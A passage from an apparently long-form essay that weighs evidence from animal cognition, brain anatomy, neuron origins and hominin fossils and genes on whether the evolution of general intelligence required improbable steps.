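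Birds did worse on MacLean's other task, the A-not-B test. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds* reanalyses the results and finds that monkeys and apes were the only group to beat chance. Kabadayi and colleagues had already criticised this part of the study because each animal had only one trial and only four of the seven bird species took part. Monkeys don't pass reliably either. In *Higher eigenvector centrality in grooming network is linked to better inhibitory control* (2024), 86 Japanese macaques succeeded 37 percent of the time, when guessing would give 33 percent. The two tasks give different results for birds, and neither is a good enough measure to settle how birds compare with apes.

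Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, made a broader comparison by adapting a set of tests that other researchers had given to chimpanzees, orangutans and small children. Eight hand-raised ravens attempted 15 tasks at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months old, although one bird stopped taking part during the second round. The birds had to follow food hidden under moving cups, choose the larger of two amounts, work out from a rattle which cup held a peanut, and follow a person's gaze. The ravens scored about as well as the apes on quantities and on reading a person's intentions, slightly worse on causes and communication, and clearly worse on the spatial tasks.

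How much this similarity means depends on how well the tests separate species. Macaques and baboons, which few people would rank with chimpanzees, scored about as well as great apes on most of the same tests. Children aged two and a half did no better than chimpanzees on the physical tasks, though they did much better on the social ones. Those children will later learn algebra, so the physical tests miss much of what distinguishes humans.

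Low scores are hard to interpret too. Four parrot species performed at chance on nearly all these tests, although other studies report remarkable abilities in parrots. Pika and colleagues suggest that the relationship between bird and experimenter may explain some of the difference between the ravens' and parrots' scores, since the people who tested the ravens had also raised them.

### How bird forebrains compare with ours

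A raven's brain has about one twenty-fifth the volume of a chimpanzee's. Birds partly make up for this with small, densely packed neurons. In 2016 Olkowicz and colleagues counted the neurons of parrots and songbirds, a group that includes crows. Their paper, *Bird brains*, reports that these birds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size, and keep a larger share of them in the forebrain than mammals do. Even so, if the number of neurons in primates grows roughly in proportion to brain size, a chimpanzee has about 13 times as many as a raven.

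The organisation of these neurons is more direct evidence of how independently bird and mammal intelligence evolved. In both groups, the outer part of the forebrain, called the pallium, does much of the most complex processing. In mammals it consists mainly of the cortex, which has six layers of cells. Yet birds, reptiles and mammals all process sensory information with a similar circuit of three kinds of neuron. The first kind receives signals from the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain, the second combines them, and the third sends the result to other regions. The circuit could have been inherited from a common ancestor that lived about 320 million years ago, or each group could have evolved it separately.

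Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, compared the embryos of chicks, geckos and mice. They reasoned that neurons with a common origin should develop in the same part of the embryonic brain and in the same order. To see when each kind of neuron forms, they injected chick embryos at three stages with a chemical that marks newly made cells. In one of the chick's two main circuits, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form first, whereas in mice other neurons form before them. The last neurons to form in mice combine signals, while the last to form in that chick region take no part in the circuit. The chick circuit also grows from a different region of the embryonic pallium than the mouse circuit does.

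The researchers then compared which genes the cells use. Inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, were very similar in chicks and mice, but most excitatory neurons, which activate others, were not. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025) compared chickens, mice and reptiles and found much the same, except that excitatory neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, were alike across the groups. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the sensory circuits evolved separately and converged on a similar design, partly because similar demands shaped them.

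If they are right, evolution produced a workable circuit more than once by different developmental routes, which is what we would expect if the design is easy to evolve. But chicks, geckos and mice are not notable for their intelligence, so this result concerns circuitry that more and less intelligent species share. The dispute about origins also continues. According to *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* (2026), biologists still disagree about how many basic divisions the pallium has and which ones correspond across vertebrates.

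A layered cortex does not seem to be necessary for clever behaviour. *Conscious birds* (2025) describes cortex-like layers and columns in birds, but only in the sensory parts of the pallium. The bird region that works most like the mammalian prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and control, lies outside those sensory parts.

### Whether animals have a general ability

An animal could perform many impressive feats using a separate specialised mechanism for each, so the feats alone do not show general intelligence. Researchers therefore ask whether animals that do well on one kind of problem also do well on others. People who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single factor called *g*.

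Lefebvre describes two studies with similar findings across primate species. Simon Reader and colleagues combined five measures of ability: innovation, tool use, social learning, deception, and extracting hidden or protected food. They added three measures of lifestyle: the variety of the diet, the share of fruit in it, and group size. They then used a statistical method to group measures that vary together. All five abilities fell into one group, or factor, and the three lifestyle measures into another. Robert Deaner and colleagues also found a common factor in nine types of laboratory task across 24 groups of primates.

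Factors like these explain only part of the differences between animals. In humans and other mammals, the first factor usually accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in a set of cognitive tests. If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, the first factor of k tests accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variation, so 40 percent on ten tests corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33. Ten unrelated tests would give about 10 percent, or somewhat more by chance in a small sample. Animals that do well on one test tend to do well on others, but with many exceptions.

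The pattern could also have causes other than a general ability to reason. Motivation, attention or comfort in captivity might raise an animal's scores on many laboratory tests. Counts of innovations and tool use come from surveys of published anecdotes, so they share some biases, although the innovation counts also agree with several laboratory results. A common factor also does not measure how wide a range of things a species can learn. A species could rank first on all five of Reader's measures and still be unable to learn anything very different from what its ancestors did.

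Barton and Barrett reject placing species on one scale of intelligence, which they compare to judging engines by acceleration alone. The primate data seem to support a single scale better than that comparison suggests, since a species' position on it does predict something about how the species will perform on a new task. But these studies compare primates only with other primates, so they can't show that an octopus has a general ability of the same kind.

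### What several origins imply about the odds

Suppose that, on a planet with simple nervous systems, complex problem-solving evolves λ times on average outside the observers' own lineage. The count leaves out that lineage because observers are certain to find it there. If the origins are independent of one another, the chance of at least three is

1 − e^−λ × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

The probability of three or more cases is about 0.58 for λ = 3 and about 2 in 10 million for λ = 0.01. Finding three or more therefore favours the higher rate by about 3.5 million to 1. Birds, octopuses, elephants and dolphins would make four cases, or five if crows and parrots are treated as separate origins.

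The result depends heavily on how many of these origins were independent. Elephants and dolphins inherited the same basic mammalian brain we did, so a sceptic might count only birds and octopuses, or octopuses alone.

| Independent origins | Chance if λ = 3 | Chance if λ = 0.01 | Factor in favour of λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 95 percent | 1 percent | About 95 |
| At least two | 80 percent | 1 in 20,000 | About 16,000 |
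| At least three | 58 percent | 1 in 6 million | About 3.5 million |

The octopus alone is fairly strong evidence that this level of ability is not extremely rare. But people chose the level after seeing what animals can do. A lower standard would include more lineages, and one that required human language would include none. The result therefore applies to roughly the abilities of crows, elephants and octopuses. Even if λ is high for those abilities, it could be tiny for human intelligence.

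### Luck in a shared ancestor

Clever animals may all have inherited the same lucky development from a common ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with eyes. Humans, octopuses and fruit flies have very different eyes, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and share some of the genes that control eye development, such as PAX6. They inherited both the proteins and the genes from a common ancestor. Clever animals may likewise have inherited some obscure feature, which no one has noticed, that made their nervous systems unusually easy to extend.

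The selection effect could hide this luck completely. Let q be the chance that early animals on a planet acquire the helpful feature. Suppose that complex problem-solving evolves three times on average in other lineages if they acquire it, and that neither problem-solving nor observers ever evolve if they don't. Across all planets with early animals, the chance that problem-solving evolves three or more times in other lineages is 0.58 × q. But every observer lives on a planet where early animals acquired the feature, so an observer's chance of seeing three or more cases is 0.58 whatever q is. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with intelligent observers as the reference class, clever crows and octopuses provide no evidence about q, even if it is 1 in 10^1000.

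This possibility can't be excluded, but it requires the lucky feature to have been present in a tiny worm at least 560 million years ago, before any of these lineages had a large brain. Since selection does not plan ahead, the feature must have been useful for something else or have spread by chance. The citrate experiment is a small-scale precedent, because mutations that adapted the bacteria to other conditions later made citrate use easier to evolve. But it does not show that the worm's feature was very unlikely to evolve, and the idea would be more convincing if someone could identify the feature.

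Whatever the ancestor supplied, its descendants still had a great deal to evolve, such as a lens to go with inherited opsins, or a crow's brain from a few simple nerve cells. Those later stages happened repeatedly, so the evidence from convergence still applies to them.

### Similar behaviour from different mechanisms

Barton and Barrett accept that octopuses behave intelligently but object to inferring that their minds work like ours. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and an amputated arm continues to make complex exploratory movements. Octopuses are also mostly solitary and short-lived, unlike large-brained vertebrates. Different pressures may have shaped their brains. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) contrasts with the popular theory that group life drove the growth of primate brains.

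Bodies affect the results of cognitive tests even in animals much closer to us. In an experiment Barton and Barrett describe, researchers performed sleight-of-hand tricks for three primate species. How well a species predicted the outcome depended on how far it could move its thumb against its fingers. Human babies who fail the A-not-B task, in which they search for a hidden object, can pass it if an experimenter puts weights on their arms at the right moment. If success depended only on an abstract idea of the object, the weights should make no difference. Similar test scores are therefore poor evidence that two animals use the same mental process.

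Different mechanisms may, however, support Non-hard Intelligence. If octopuses and crows solve problems in different ways, then evolution found at least two ways to do it. The objection succeeds against the more specific claim that the mechanism behind human intelligence evolves easily. An octopus is evidence for that claim only if something like its nervous system could eventually support human-level thought.

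### Whether these designs could reach human level

Shulman and Bostrom make the same point with chess programs, which beat every human at chess but use methods that can't easily be adapted to other tasks. A crow's brain might be limited in a similar way. If so, we could learn little from how easily crows evolved about how hard it is to reach human intelligence, however well crows did on tests designed for apes.

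No clever lineage outside our own has reached human level, but this may be because of their bodies or short lives rather than a dead end in brain design. Flying animals have to stay light, which limits the size of their brains. Octopuses live short lives, so they have little time to benefit from learning. Whales and dolphins may lack the limbs to make much use of tools, even if they could think of them. The absence of a second human-level species is also weak evidence of a dead end, because the first could prevent others from evolving.

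There is limited evidence that larger bird brains are more capable. Kabadayi and colleagues combined their results with MacLean's and found that, across ten species, birds with larger brains did better on the cylinder task. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* (2022) reports that birds with more neurons in the pallium also produce more innovations. But the largest brain among the three species that Kabadayi and colleagues tested, the raven's, was less than 15 cubic centimetres. Nobody knows what a bird brain the size of a chimpanzee's could do, so we can't project the trend to human level with any confidence.

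### The part of the path that convergence covers

The evidence is good for the stretch of evolution between an animal with a very simple nervous system and one that solves problems about as well as a crow or an elephant. This stretch covers most of the time involved, since roughly 99 percent of the time from the split between the octopus and human lineages to today had passed before the human and chimpanzee lineages separated.

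Someone who accepts Hard Intelligence and thinks this stretch after the wormlike ancestor needed extraordinary luck would have to explain why other lineages had similar luck. They could more plausibly place the luck in that ancestor or earlier, such as at the origin of neurons, or in the step from apes to humans.

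## Changes in the architecture of nervous systems

One view is that selection usually improves the kind of nervous system a lineage already has. Occasionally, though, the way information moves through the system changes, which makes possible abilities that the old design could not support. This view lies between steady improvement and a single improbable leap. If it is right, the hardness premise depends on whether those occasional changes were improbable.

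### Major transitions

In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described a few "major transitions" in the history of life, changes in inheritance and organisation that altered what could evolve afterwards. Examples include the joining of separate genes into chromosomes and the origins of eukaryotic cells and multicellular bodies. A novelty can be large and useful without being a major transition in this sense.

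Chromosomes show how such a change could begin. Genes on the same chromosome replicate together, so they have less opportunity to compete, and genes that work well together end up in the same offspring. Selection could favor chromosomes for these immediate benefits alone. Organisms with chromosomes could later evolve networks of genes and complicated ways of developing.

Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, apply the idea to nervous systems. They look for changes in control flow, meaning the routes information takes between the senses and the muscles and how parts of the system influence each other. Animals just before and just after such a change might behave almost identically, but their descendants could evolve very different abilities.

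### Five architectures

Organisms without neurons send chemical signals through the body, which is slow and imprecise over long distances. The first transition produced a decentralised architecture, a net of neurons with no brain, in which local sensation leads to local movement. Jellyfish, corals and the small freshwater polyp *Hydra* have such nets. *Hydra* has three separate nets, one that narrows the body, one that contracts it into a ball, and one that stretches it in response to light. Animals with nerve nets can learn to ignore a harmless stimulus, and sea anemones can learn simple associations. However, Barron and colleagues argue that a complex body with limbs needs central coordination.

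Flatworms and roundworms have a centralised architecture. A brain in the head gathers signals from the sense organs and sends commands to the body, so information flows mostly from sensation to action. Worms can combine different senses, generalise from one stimulus to similar ones, and learn that the meaning of a cue depends on its context. But the brain becomes a bottleneck, and damage to it is much more serious than damage to one part of a nerve net.

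Insects have a recurrent architecture, in which much of the information travels in loops and later stages of processing affect earlier ones. A signal can keep circulating after its cause has gone, which gives the insect a working memory and lets it connect events separated in time. The brain can also use a copy of a movement command to cancel the sensations that the movement causes. Recurrent networks are harder to train than one-way networks, so they need more experience before they work well.

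Vertebrates and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, have what Barron and colleagues call a laminated architecture, in which several looping systems process the same information in parallel and influence each other. The term refers to these parallel systems rather than visible layers, so it includes birds. In mammals, loops between the cortex and the basal ganglia select a goal, while loops between the cortex and the cerebellum refine the movements needed to reach it. A laminated brain can predict the consequences of an action over several timescales. It can also evolve new functions more easily, because one pathway can change while another keeps doing the old job. However, its parts can still interfere with each other when two tasks need the same information at once.

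Barron and colleagues attribute the fifth architecture, reflection, to humans. A reflective brain represents its own control flow and can change it to suit the task, so a person can learn better methods of solving problems as well as particular solutions. Ordinary computers can do something similar, because a program can modify its own instructions. Barron and colleagues take no position on whether reflection required language or language required reflection. All this flexibility would be of little use to a small, short-lived animal, and brains use a lot of energy. The human brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass but uses 20 percent of its energy.

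### Whether neurons evolved once or twice

Almost all animals have neurons, but sponges and placozoans (tiny, flat sea creatures) do not. Biologists disagree about how often neurons evolved, mainly because of comb jellies, transparent predators that are not closely related to jellyfish. Comb jellies have neurons, but they may have branched off from all other animals before sponges did.

Biologists long assumed that sponges branched off first. Scientific American's *What were the first animals?* recounts how Casey Dunn and colleagues challenged this in 2008, when they compared genes from 77 organisms and found that comb jellies came first. *Independent origins of neurons and synapses* points out that neurons could have evolved once or more than once on either family tree:

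| | If sponges branched off first | If comb jellies branched off first |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons evolved once | They could have appeared after the sponges branched off | The ancestor of all animals had them, and sponges lost them |
| Neurons evolved twice | They appeared separately in comb jellies and in other animals | They appeared separately in comb jellies and in other animals, and sponges never had them |

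Darrin Schultz and colleagues used a new kind of evidence, the positions of genes on chromosomes, in their 2023 paper *Ancient gene linkages support ctenophores as sister to other animals*. They report that sponges share certain chromosome fusions with most other animals, while comb jellies keep the older arrangement found in animals' single-celled relatives. Once genes from two fused chromosomes have mixed, the change is very unlikely to reverse, which suggests that comb jellies branched off before the fusions happened.

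Copley (2025), in *Sponges, ctenophores, and the statistical significance of syntenies*, argues that Schultz and colleagues' statistical method makes the gene groupings they found look more significant than they are. To estimate how often genes would group together by chance, they shuffled the genes of each species independently, as if the animals were unrelated. With a different test, Copley could confirm only two of five fusions using one single-celled relative for comparison, and three of four using another.

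In November 2025, shortly before Copley's paper appeared, Jacob Steenwyk and Nicole King published an analysis that favoured sponges, but Dunn and colleagues found errors in it. Thorp (2026) explains in *Retraction of Research Article* that unequal numbers of sponges and comb jellies had biased one measure, and that the software had mishandled another part of the analysis. *Science* retracted the paper in February 2026 at the authors' request. Dunn says the corrected data strongly support comb jellies.

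The evidence now seems to favour comb jellies, but according to *Toward a genomic understanding of the tree of life*, a review from the same month, the debate shows no sign of ending. The first two branches may have separated less than five million years apart, around 600 million years ago, which left little time for genetic changes that would show which came first.

*Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore* describes a comb jelly whose main nerve net is a continuous web of fused cells. In most other animals, neurons are separate and communicate across junctions called synapses. In *Homologous vs. homocratic neurons*, Moroz and Romanova (2023) infer from the great molecular differences between animal groups that neurons may have evolved two or even three times.

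Jékely, Paps and Nielsen (2015), however, argue in *The phylogenetic position of ctenophores and the origin(s) of nervous systems* that shared signalling molecules and synapse components fit a common origin of nervous systems. Sponges could have lost their neurons, since myxozoans, tiny relatives of jellyfish, almost certainly lost theirs (*Did Neurons Evolve Twice?*, Scientific American).

In *Molecular and electrophysiological properties underlying calcium signaling in muscle cells of ctenophores*, Bobkov, Vargas and colleagues (2026) found that comb jelly muscle cells produce electrical signals in much the same way as the excitable cells of other animals. They conclude that the nerve and muscle cells of all these groups descend from an excitable cell in the last common ancestor of animals. That cell need not have been a neuron, so the result is compatible with neurons evolving once, or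 evolving twice from the same kind of cell.

If neurons evolved twice, that would be good evidence that they evolve fairly readily once animals have excitable cells. A single origin would be much weaker evidence that they are hard to evolve, because later lineages inherited neurons and did not need to evolve them again.

If the common ancestor had no neurons, the timing is also evidence against neurons being a hard step. The main animal groups separated within perhaps tens of millions of years, and our ancestors must have acquired neurons in that time. If neurons were one of five hard steps in a habitable window of 5.6 billion years, the chance of a wait of 50 million years or less would be 1 − (1 − 0.05/5.6)⁵, or about 4 percent. If the common ancestor already had neurons, the length of the wait is unknown.

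### How often the later changes happened

Nervous systems have repeatedly become more or less centralised, according to *Revisiting nerve nets* (Jokura and Jékely, 2026). In xenacoelomorphs, a group of simple marine worms, nerve fibres probably gathered into bundles several times independently, and in some lineages the nervous system became more diffuse again. Box jellyfish also have a partly centralised system, with a nerve ring linking four sensory centres that each contain two camera-like eyes.

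Jokura and Jékely also think centralisation in jellyfish and in animals like us could share an origin, perhaps in a simple ring of nerves around the mouth. Many centralised nervous systems use similar genes to arrange their cells, whereas nerve nets differ greatly in their fine structure. A shared origin would make the repeated changes less independent, but they would still show that centralisation evolves easily in animals with the right inherited genes.

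The three-banded panther worm may preserve an intermediate stage in brain evolution. The Transmitter's *The three-banded panther worm rewrites brain evolution* (2026) reports that its neurons are packed in the head but do not form specialised regions. Brains might therefore have become centralised first and divided into regions later, which would break one large change into two smaller ones. However, Jokura and Jékely think this worm's ancestors had a less diffuse nervous system, so it may not preserve an early stage.

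Barron and colleagues do not count the origins of the other architectures, but the family tree allows a rough estimate. The laminated architecture probably evolved at least twice, because the wormlike ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates was too simple to have had it. Recurrence may also have evolved more than once. Insects are more closely related to roundworms, whose nervous systems carry information mostly one way, than to octopuses or vertebrates, so either the insect lineage acquired its loops separately or the roundworms lost most of theirs. These counts depend on broad categories, and the similarities between an octopus's brain and a mammal's may be limited. Reflection has only one example on the list, so we can learn little from counting its origins about how hard it was to evolve.

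### Open-ended learning as a marker

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have a different list of five transitions: learning with a nervous system, simple associative learning, unlimited associative learning, imagination, and thinking with symbols. An animal with unlimited associative learning can learn to connect a practically endless variety of experiences and actions, across many domains, with good or bad results.

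Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016), in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, propose this ability as a marker of the first conscious animals. Their approach follows the chemist Tibor Gánti, who treated an open-ended capacity for heredity as a marker of life (*Consciousness*, 2025). Simpler learning would be a poor marker, because people can learn to fear things they have not consciously perceived (*In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's book).

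Such animals' learning is relevant to general intelligence whether or not they are conscious. If Ginsburg and Jablonka are right, some breadth of learning evolved long before humans. Bronfman and colleagues also describe different anatomical bases for this learning in different groups of animals, which would be consistent with it having evolved several times but doesn't prove that it did.

Barron and colleagues object to defining transitions by abilities. If a new ability was useful at once, ordinary selection explains it and there is no need to call it a major transition. If it was useful only to later descendants, its origin is left unexplained. This is a good reason to look for the structural change behind an ability, but a list of abilities and a list of structural changes can both be right. Recurrent loops, for example, might have spread because they saved energy, and then made more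 open-ended learning possible.

### Lists that end with humans

A list of transitions that leads to humans may simply reflect what humans find important about themselves. Barron and colleagues criticise earlier proposals on these grounds and describe their own transitions as "cumulative but not progressive", meaning that later architectures build on earlier ones but are not better in general. A roundworm can survive damage that would cripple a more complex animal, and honeybees can navigate after a few short learning flights. Jokura and Jékely similarly argue that jellyfish nerve nets are highly evolved for swimming, and they criticise the habit of ranking living species from primitive to advanced.

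This answers the objection that the list ranks animals, but not the objection that its events were chosen selectively. All five changes happened in our ancestry, and the last is unique to humans. A biologist who started from octopuses might choose different events. The list therefore doesn't show that general intelligence had exactly five obstacles, or that every route to it must pass through the same five architectures.

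### Large effects from small beginnings

A change can affect everything that evolves after it and still have been likely to happen, because its chance of spreading depends mainly on its immediate advantages and disadvantages rather than on what descendants later do with it. Barron and colleagues suggest that the first benefit was usually efficiency, and that a lineage may have gained no new ability when it went through a transition.

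The first nerve nets could have been useful even if their connections were crude. Jokura and Jékely describe simulations in which short, random extensions from cells helped waves of contraction spread across a larger body. Centralisation saves wiring, since connecting 20 parts of a body directly to one another takes 190 links, but connecting each part to a single centre takes only 20.

Recurrence can reduce the number of neurons a task requires. Suppose a task needs ten rounds of processing, each using 1,000 neurons. A one-way network would need 10,000 neurons, while a loop could use the same 1,000 ten times. Loops need not evolve all at once, since roundworms have some in a nervous system that otherwise runs mostly one way. Once descendants depend on abilities that only loops can support, they are unlikely to return to the old design. The transition may then look like a leap even if it began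 with a small reduction in the number of neurons needed.

Barron and colleagues offer these only as possible explanations, and brains leave few fossils to test them against. They say much less about how lamination and reflection began. Reflection makes complex tasks more efficient, but they do not describe useful intermediate stages between an ape's brain and a human one. Reflection is also not known to have evolved more than once, so it is the best candidate on their list for an improbable transition.

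## The growth of the human brain in fossils, genes and cell counts

If the route from apes to humans included an improbable change, it may have left traces in skulls, genes or tools. Brains don't fossilise, but the inside of a skull gives a good estimate of the brain's volume. These are approximate figures for some well-known hominins, the species on our side of the split from chimpanzees:

| Species | When it lived (years ago) | Brain volume (cm³) |
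|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3 million | 450 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.4 to 1.6 million | 600 |
| *Homo erectus* | 1.9 million to 110,000 | 550 in the smallest early skulls, 1,250 in the largest late ones |
| *Homo naledi* | 335,000 to 240,000 | 460 to 610 |
| Neanderthals | 400,000 to 40,000 | 1,450 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 to today | 1,350 |

Brain volume therefore tripled in about 3 million years on the line leading to us, but not in every lineage. *Homo naledi* had a brain only slightly larger than an ape's even after our species had appeared.

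### Growth within species and between them

The average brain size of a group of species can rise because each species evolves a larger brain, or because large-brained species appear and small-brained ones die out. In Lab Manager's *Brain Size of Human Ancestors Evolved Gradually Over 3 Million Years*, the palaeontologist Andrew Du compares this to a football coach who can get a bigger team by sending the players to the gym, or by signing larger players and dropping the smallest.

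In *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018) measured how much of the increase in brain size came from growth within lineages and how much from species appearing and dying out. They used 94 skulls from 13 species that lived between 3.2 million and 500,000 years ago. They compared six statistical models, and a steady upward trend fitted the data far better than random drift or long stability broken by a jump. Growth within lineages accounted for 88 percent of the increase when they grouped the skulls into a few broad species, and 64 percent when they used more and narrower ones. The rest came from the arrival of larger-brained *Homo* species and the disappearance of smaller-brained relatives.

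In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024), Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues analyzed 285 skulls covering about 7 million years. They found that all the growth in brain size relative to body size happened within species, and that the formation of new species did not predict it. The trend was steeper in later species and steepest in Neanderthals, and the small-brained *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis* did not change the result. One weakness is that 184 of the skulls had no matching estimate of body mass, so the researchers drew values at random from the range known for the same species. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times to allow for this and other uncertainties.

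*Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* compared hominins with other primates and found two distinct shifts in the relationship between brain and body size, one as hominins diverged from other primates and another as humans and Neanderthals diverged from other hominins. These shifts need not have been leaps, since a few hundred thousand years of faster growth would look the same as a leap in such an analysis.

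Du and colleagues also calculated how fast ordinary natural selection could enlarge a brain. In studies of living populations, a 1 percent change in a trait typically changes the number of offspring by about 0.28 percent. Given how strongly human brain size should respond to selection, selection of this strength would enlarge the brain by about 0.0017 percent per generation. Over 300,000 years, or some 11,000 generations, the brain would grow by a factor of 1.2. At that rate, it would triple in about 1.8 million years. Growth within hominin lineages was slower than this in every period except the one from 1.7 to 1.4 million years ago, so it did not require unusually strong selection. Du and colleagues infer that selection for larger brains was intermittent.

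Brains could still have grown in short bursts that the fossils don't show. The fossils are typically dated only to within about 100,000 years, or almost 4,000 human generations, so a jump that took a few hundred generations would look like part of a smooth trend. Volume is also weak evidence of how a brain was wired. The skulls are evidence against a sudden jump in size, but the brain's organisation could have changed without one.

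### The human brain as a large primate brain

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a simple way to count brain cells. Researchers break up the tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei remain, stain them, and count a sample under a microscope. A second stain marks the neurons. *All brains are made of this* compiles these counts for 27 species, including 12 primates.

Her counts show that brain mass increases with the number of neurons at different rates in different groups of mammals. Among primates, a brain with ten times as many neurons is about ten times heavier, but among rodents it is about 35 times heavier, because the neurons also get larger. A rodent brain of human mass, about 1.5 kilograms, would have about 12 billion neurons, and a typical primate brain of that mass would have about 93 billion. Herculano-Houzel's team counted about 86 billion in humans.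 On this evidence, our brain has roughly as many neurons as we should expect for a primate brain of its size.

The match is less exact than it looks from these figures. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) argues that the data can't justify the figure of 86 billion and that the true number could be from 61 to 99 billion. The low end would be a third below the primate prediction but still five times the rodent prediction.

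If the human brain is mostly an enlarged primate brain, evolution did not need a new kind of brain tissue to produce it. Selection can also easily change the number of neurons. In *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, researchers bred guppies for larger or smaller brains, and the number of neurons changed to match.

An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, so the total number of neurons can't easily explain human intelligence. But about 98 percent of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. Its cerebral cortex has only 5.6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in ours. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* also found, in hoofed mammals, that a large or heavily folded cortex can contain surprisingly few neurons.

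Humans have more cortical neurons than elephants, but perhaps not more than whales. A 2014 study estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the main part of the cortex, which is more than twice the human number. The estimate came from counting cells in thin slices of tissue instead of dissolved tissue, but *All brains are made of this* notes that the two methods generally agree. If the estimate is right, having many cortical neurons is not enough for human-level intelligence, unless pilot whales are much more intelligent than anyone has shown.

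The primate rule predicts about 57 million neurons per gram of brain for extinct hominins. By that estimate, Neanderthals would have had about 83 billion neurons, practically the same as us, so any large difference in ability would have to come from something other than the number of neurons. *Homo naledi* would have had between 26 and 35 billion, close to the figure for a gorilla. Some researchers argue that *Homo naledi* buried its dead, but others dispute this. If it did, a fairly small brain was enough for behaviour that many people regard as distinctively human.

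### Genes that enlarge the cortex

Most neurons of the cortex form before birth, from dividing cells called progenitors. Apical progenitors line the fluid-filled cavity inside the brain and give rise to basal progenitors, which move outwards and produce most of the neurons. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute human abilities to a greater general capacity for processing information. They note that the number of neurons depends on the size of the progenitor pool and on how long it keeps producing them. A modest change in either can have a large effect. If every progenitor divided into two more progenitors one extra time, the pool would double. Two extra rounds would quadruple it, which is more than enough for the human neocortex, about three times as large as a chimpanzee's.

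Several genes found only in humans affect these cells. One of them, ARHGAP11B, increases the number of basal progenitors. When researchers added it to marmosets, which are small monkeys, the fetuses developed a larger and more folded neocortex. This is strong evidence that one gene can affect the growth of a primate's brain, but experiments on fetuses can't show whether the animals would have been more intelligent.

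Another gene, NOTCH2NLB, makes apical progenitors multiply. Eşiyok, Liutikaite and colleagues (2025) tested it together with NBPF14, its neighbour on the chromosome, in *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance*. They injected the genes' messenger RNA into single cells of embryonic mouse brains and put the genes themselves into chimpanzee organoids, which are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells.

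NOTCH2NLB alone enlarged the pool of apical progenitors but did not increase the production of basal ones, so Eşiyok and colleagues think it could not have enlarged the neocortex by itself. NBPF14 caused more cells to leave the lining of the cavity and become basal progenitors. A day after the injection into mouse brains, 43 percent of the resulting cells were still attached to the lining, compared with 66 percent without the gene. With both genes, the basal pool grew while the apical pool kept renewing itself.

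*Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications*, a 2026 study, examined this gene family in 70 human and 12 ape genome sequences. The working human copies arose between 2.2 and 3.7 million years ago, around when hominin brains began to grow. One copy, NOTCH2NLA, was present in every human sequence, while the number of other copies varied. The genes also duplicated independently in other apes, so duplications in this part of the genome are not rare, although duplications that produce a useful protein may be.

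No single gene is likely to account for the whole difference between human and chimpanzee brains. An earlier version of the same study lists at least five families of duplicated genes that may have helped to expand the frontal cortex, including one that makes connections between neurons mature more slowly. Fossils also show that brains were still growing a million years ago, which a gene that first appeared more than 2 million years ago can't explain by itself.

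Most of these genes began as incomplete copies, each producing a shortened protein that interfered with the original one or did something new. Each mutation was abrupt, but it changed the number or timing of cells in a system that already worked. The citrate-eating bacteria also depended on a duplication that gave existing parts a new use. Nobody knows how many other mutations would have enlarged the brain equally well, so we can't calculate how long evolution should have taken to find some that did.

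### Tools, fire and symbols

The record of artefacts covers roughly the second half of hominin history, according to Scientific American. It only partly follows the growth of the brain:

| Evidence | Approximate earliest date (years ago) | Typical brain volume at the time (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Stone flakes | 3.3 million | 450 |
| Hand axes | 1.8 million | 600 to 900 |
| Traces of fire | 1 million | 1,000 |
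| Regular use of fire | 400,000 | 1,200 |
| Shell beads | 140,000 | 1,350 or more |
| Paintings of animals | At least 50,000 | 1,350 or more |

The oldest stone tools come from Lomekwi in Kenya and are older than any known *Homo habilis*, the species once credited with inventing them. Toolmaking therefore began before most of the growth in brain size. Hand axes changed little for more than a million years, while brains became much larger.

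Making a hand axe seems to require more planning than striking off a simple flake. In Sapiens, the anthropologist Shelby Putt describes measuring people's brain activity while they did both. The areas active during hand-axe making are also active when trained pianists play. The overlap gives some idea of the skill involved, but living people may not use their brains as *Homo erectus* did.

The largest gap between anatomy and artefacts comes late in human evolution. Genetic Literacy Project's *Evolution’s ‘great leap forward’* (2020) dates brains of modern size to about 300,000 years ago, but complex technology and culture to only 50,000 to 65,000 years ago. The archaeologist Richard Klein proposed that a late genetic change caused this apparent leap. However, the ancestors of some southern African peoples began to separate from those of other living humans well over 100,000 years ago. All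 living populations can learn language, art and complex technology, so the biological basis for these abilities was probably in place before the separation, unless later interbreeding spread it to everyone.

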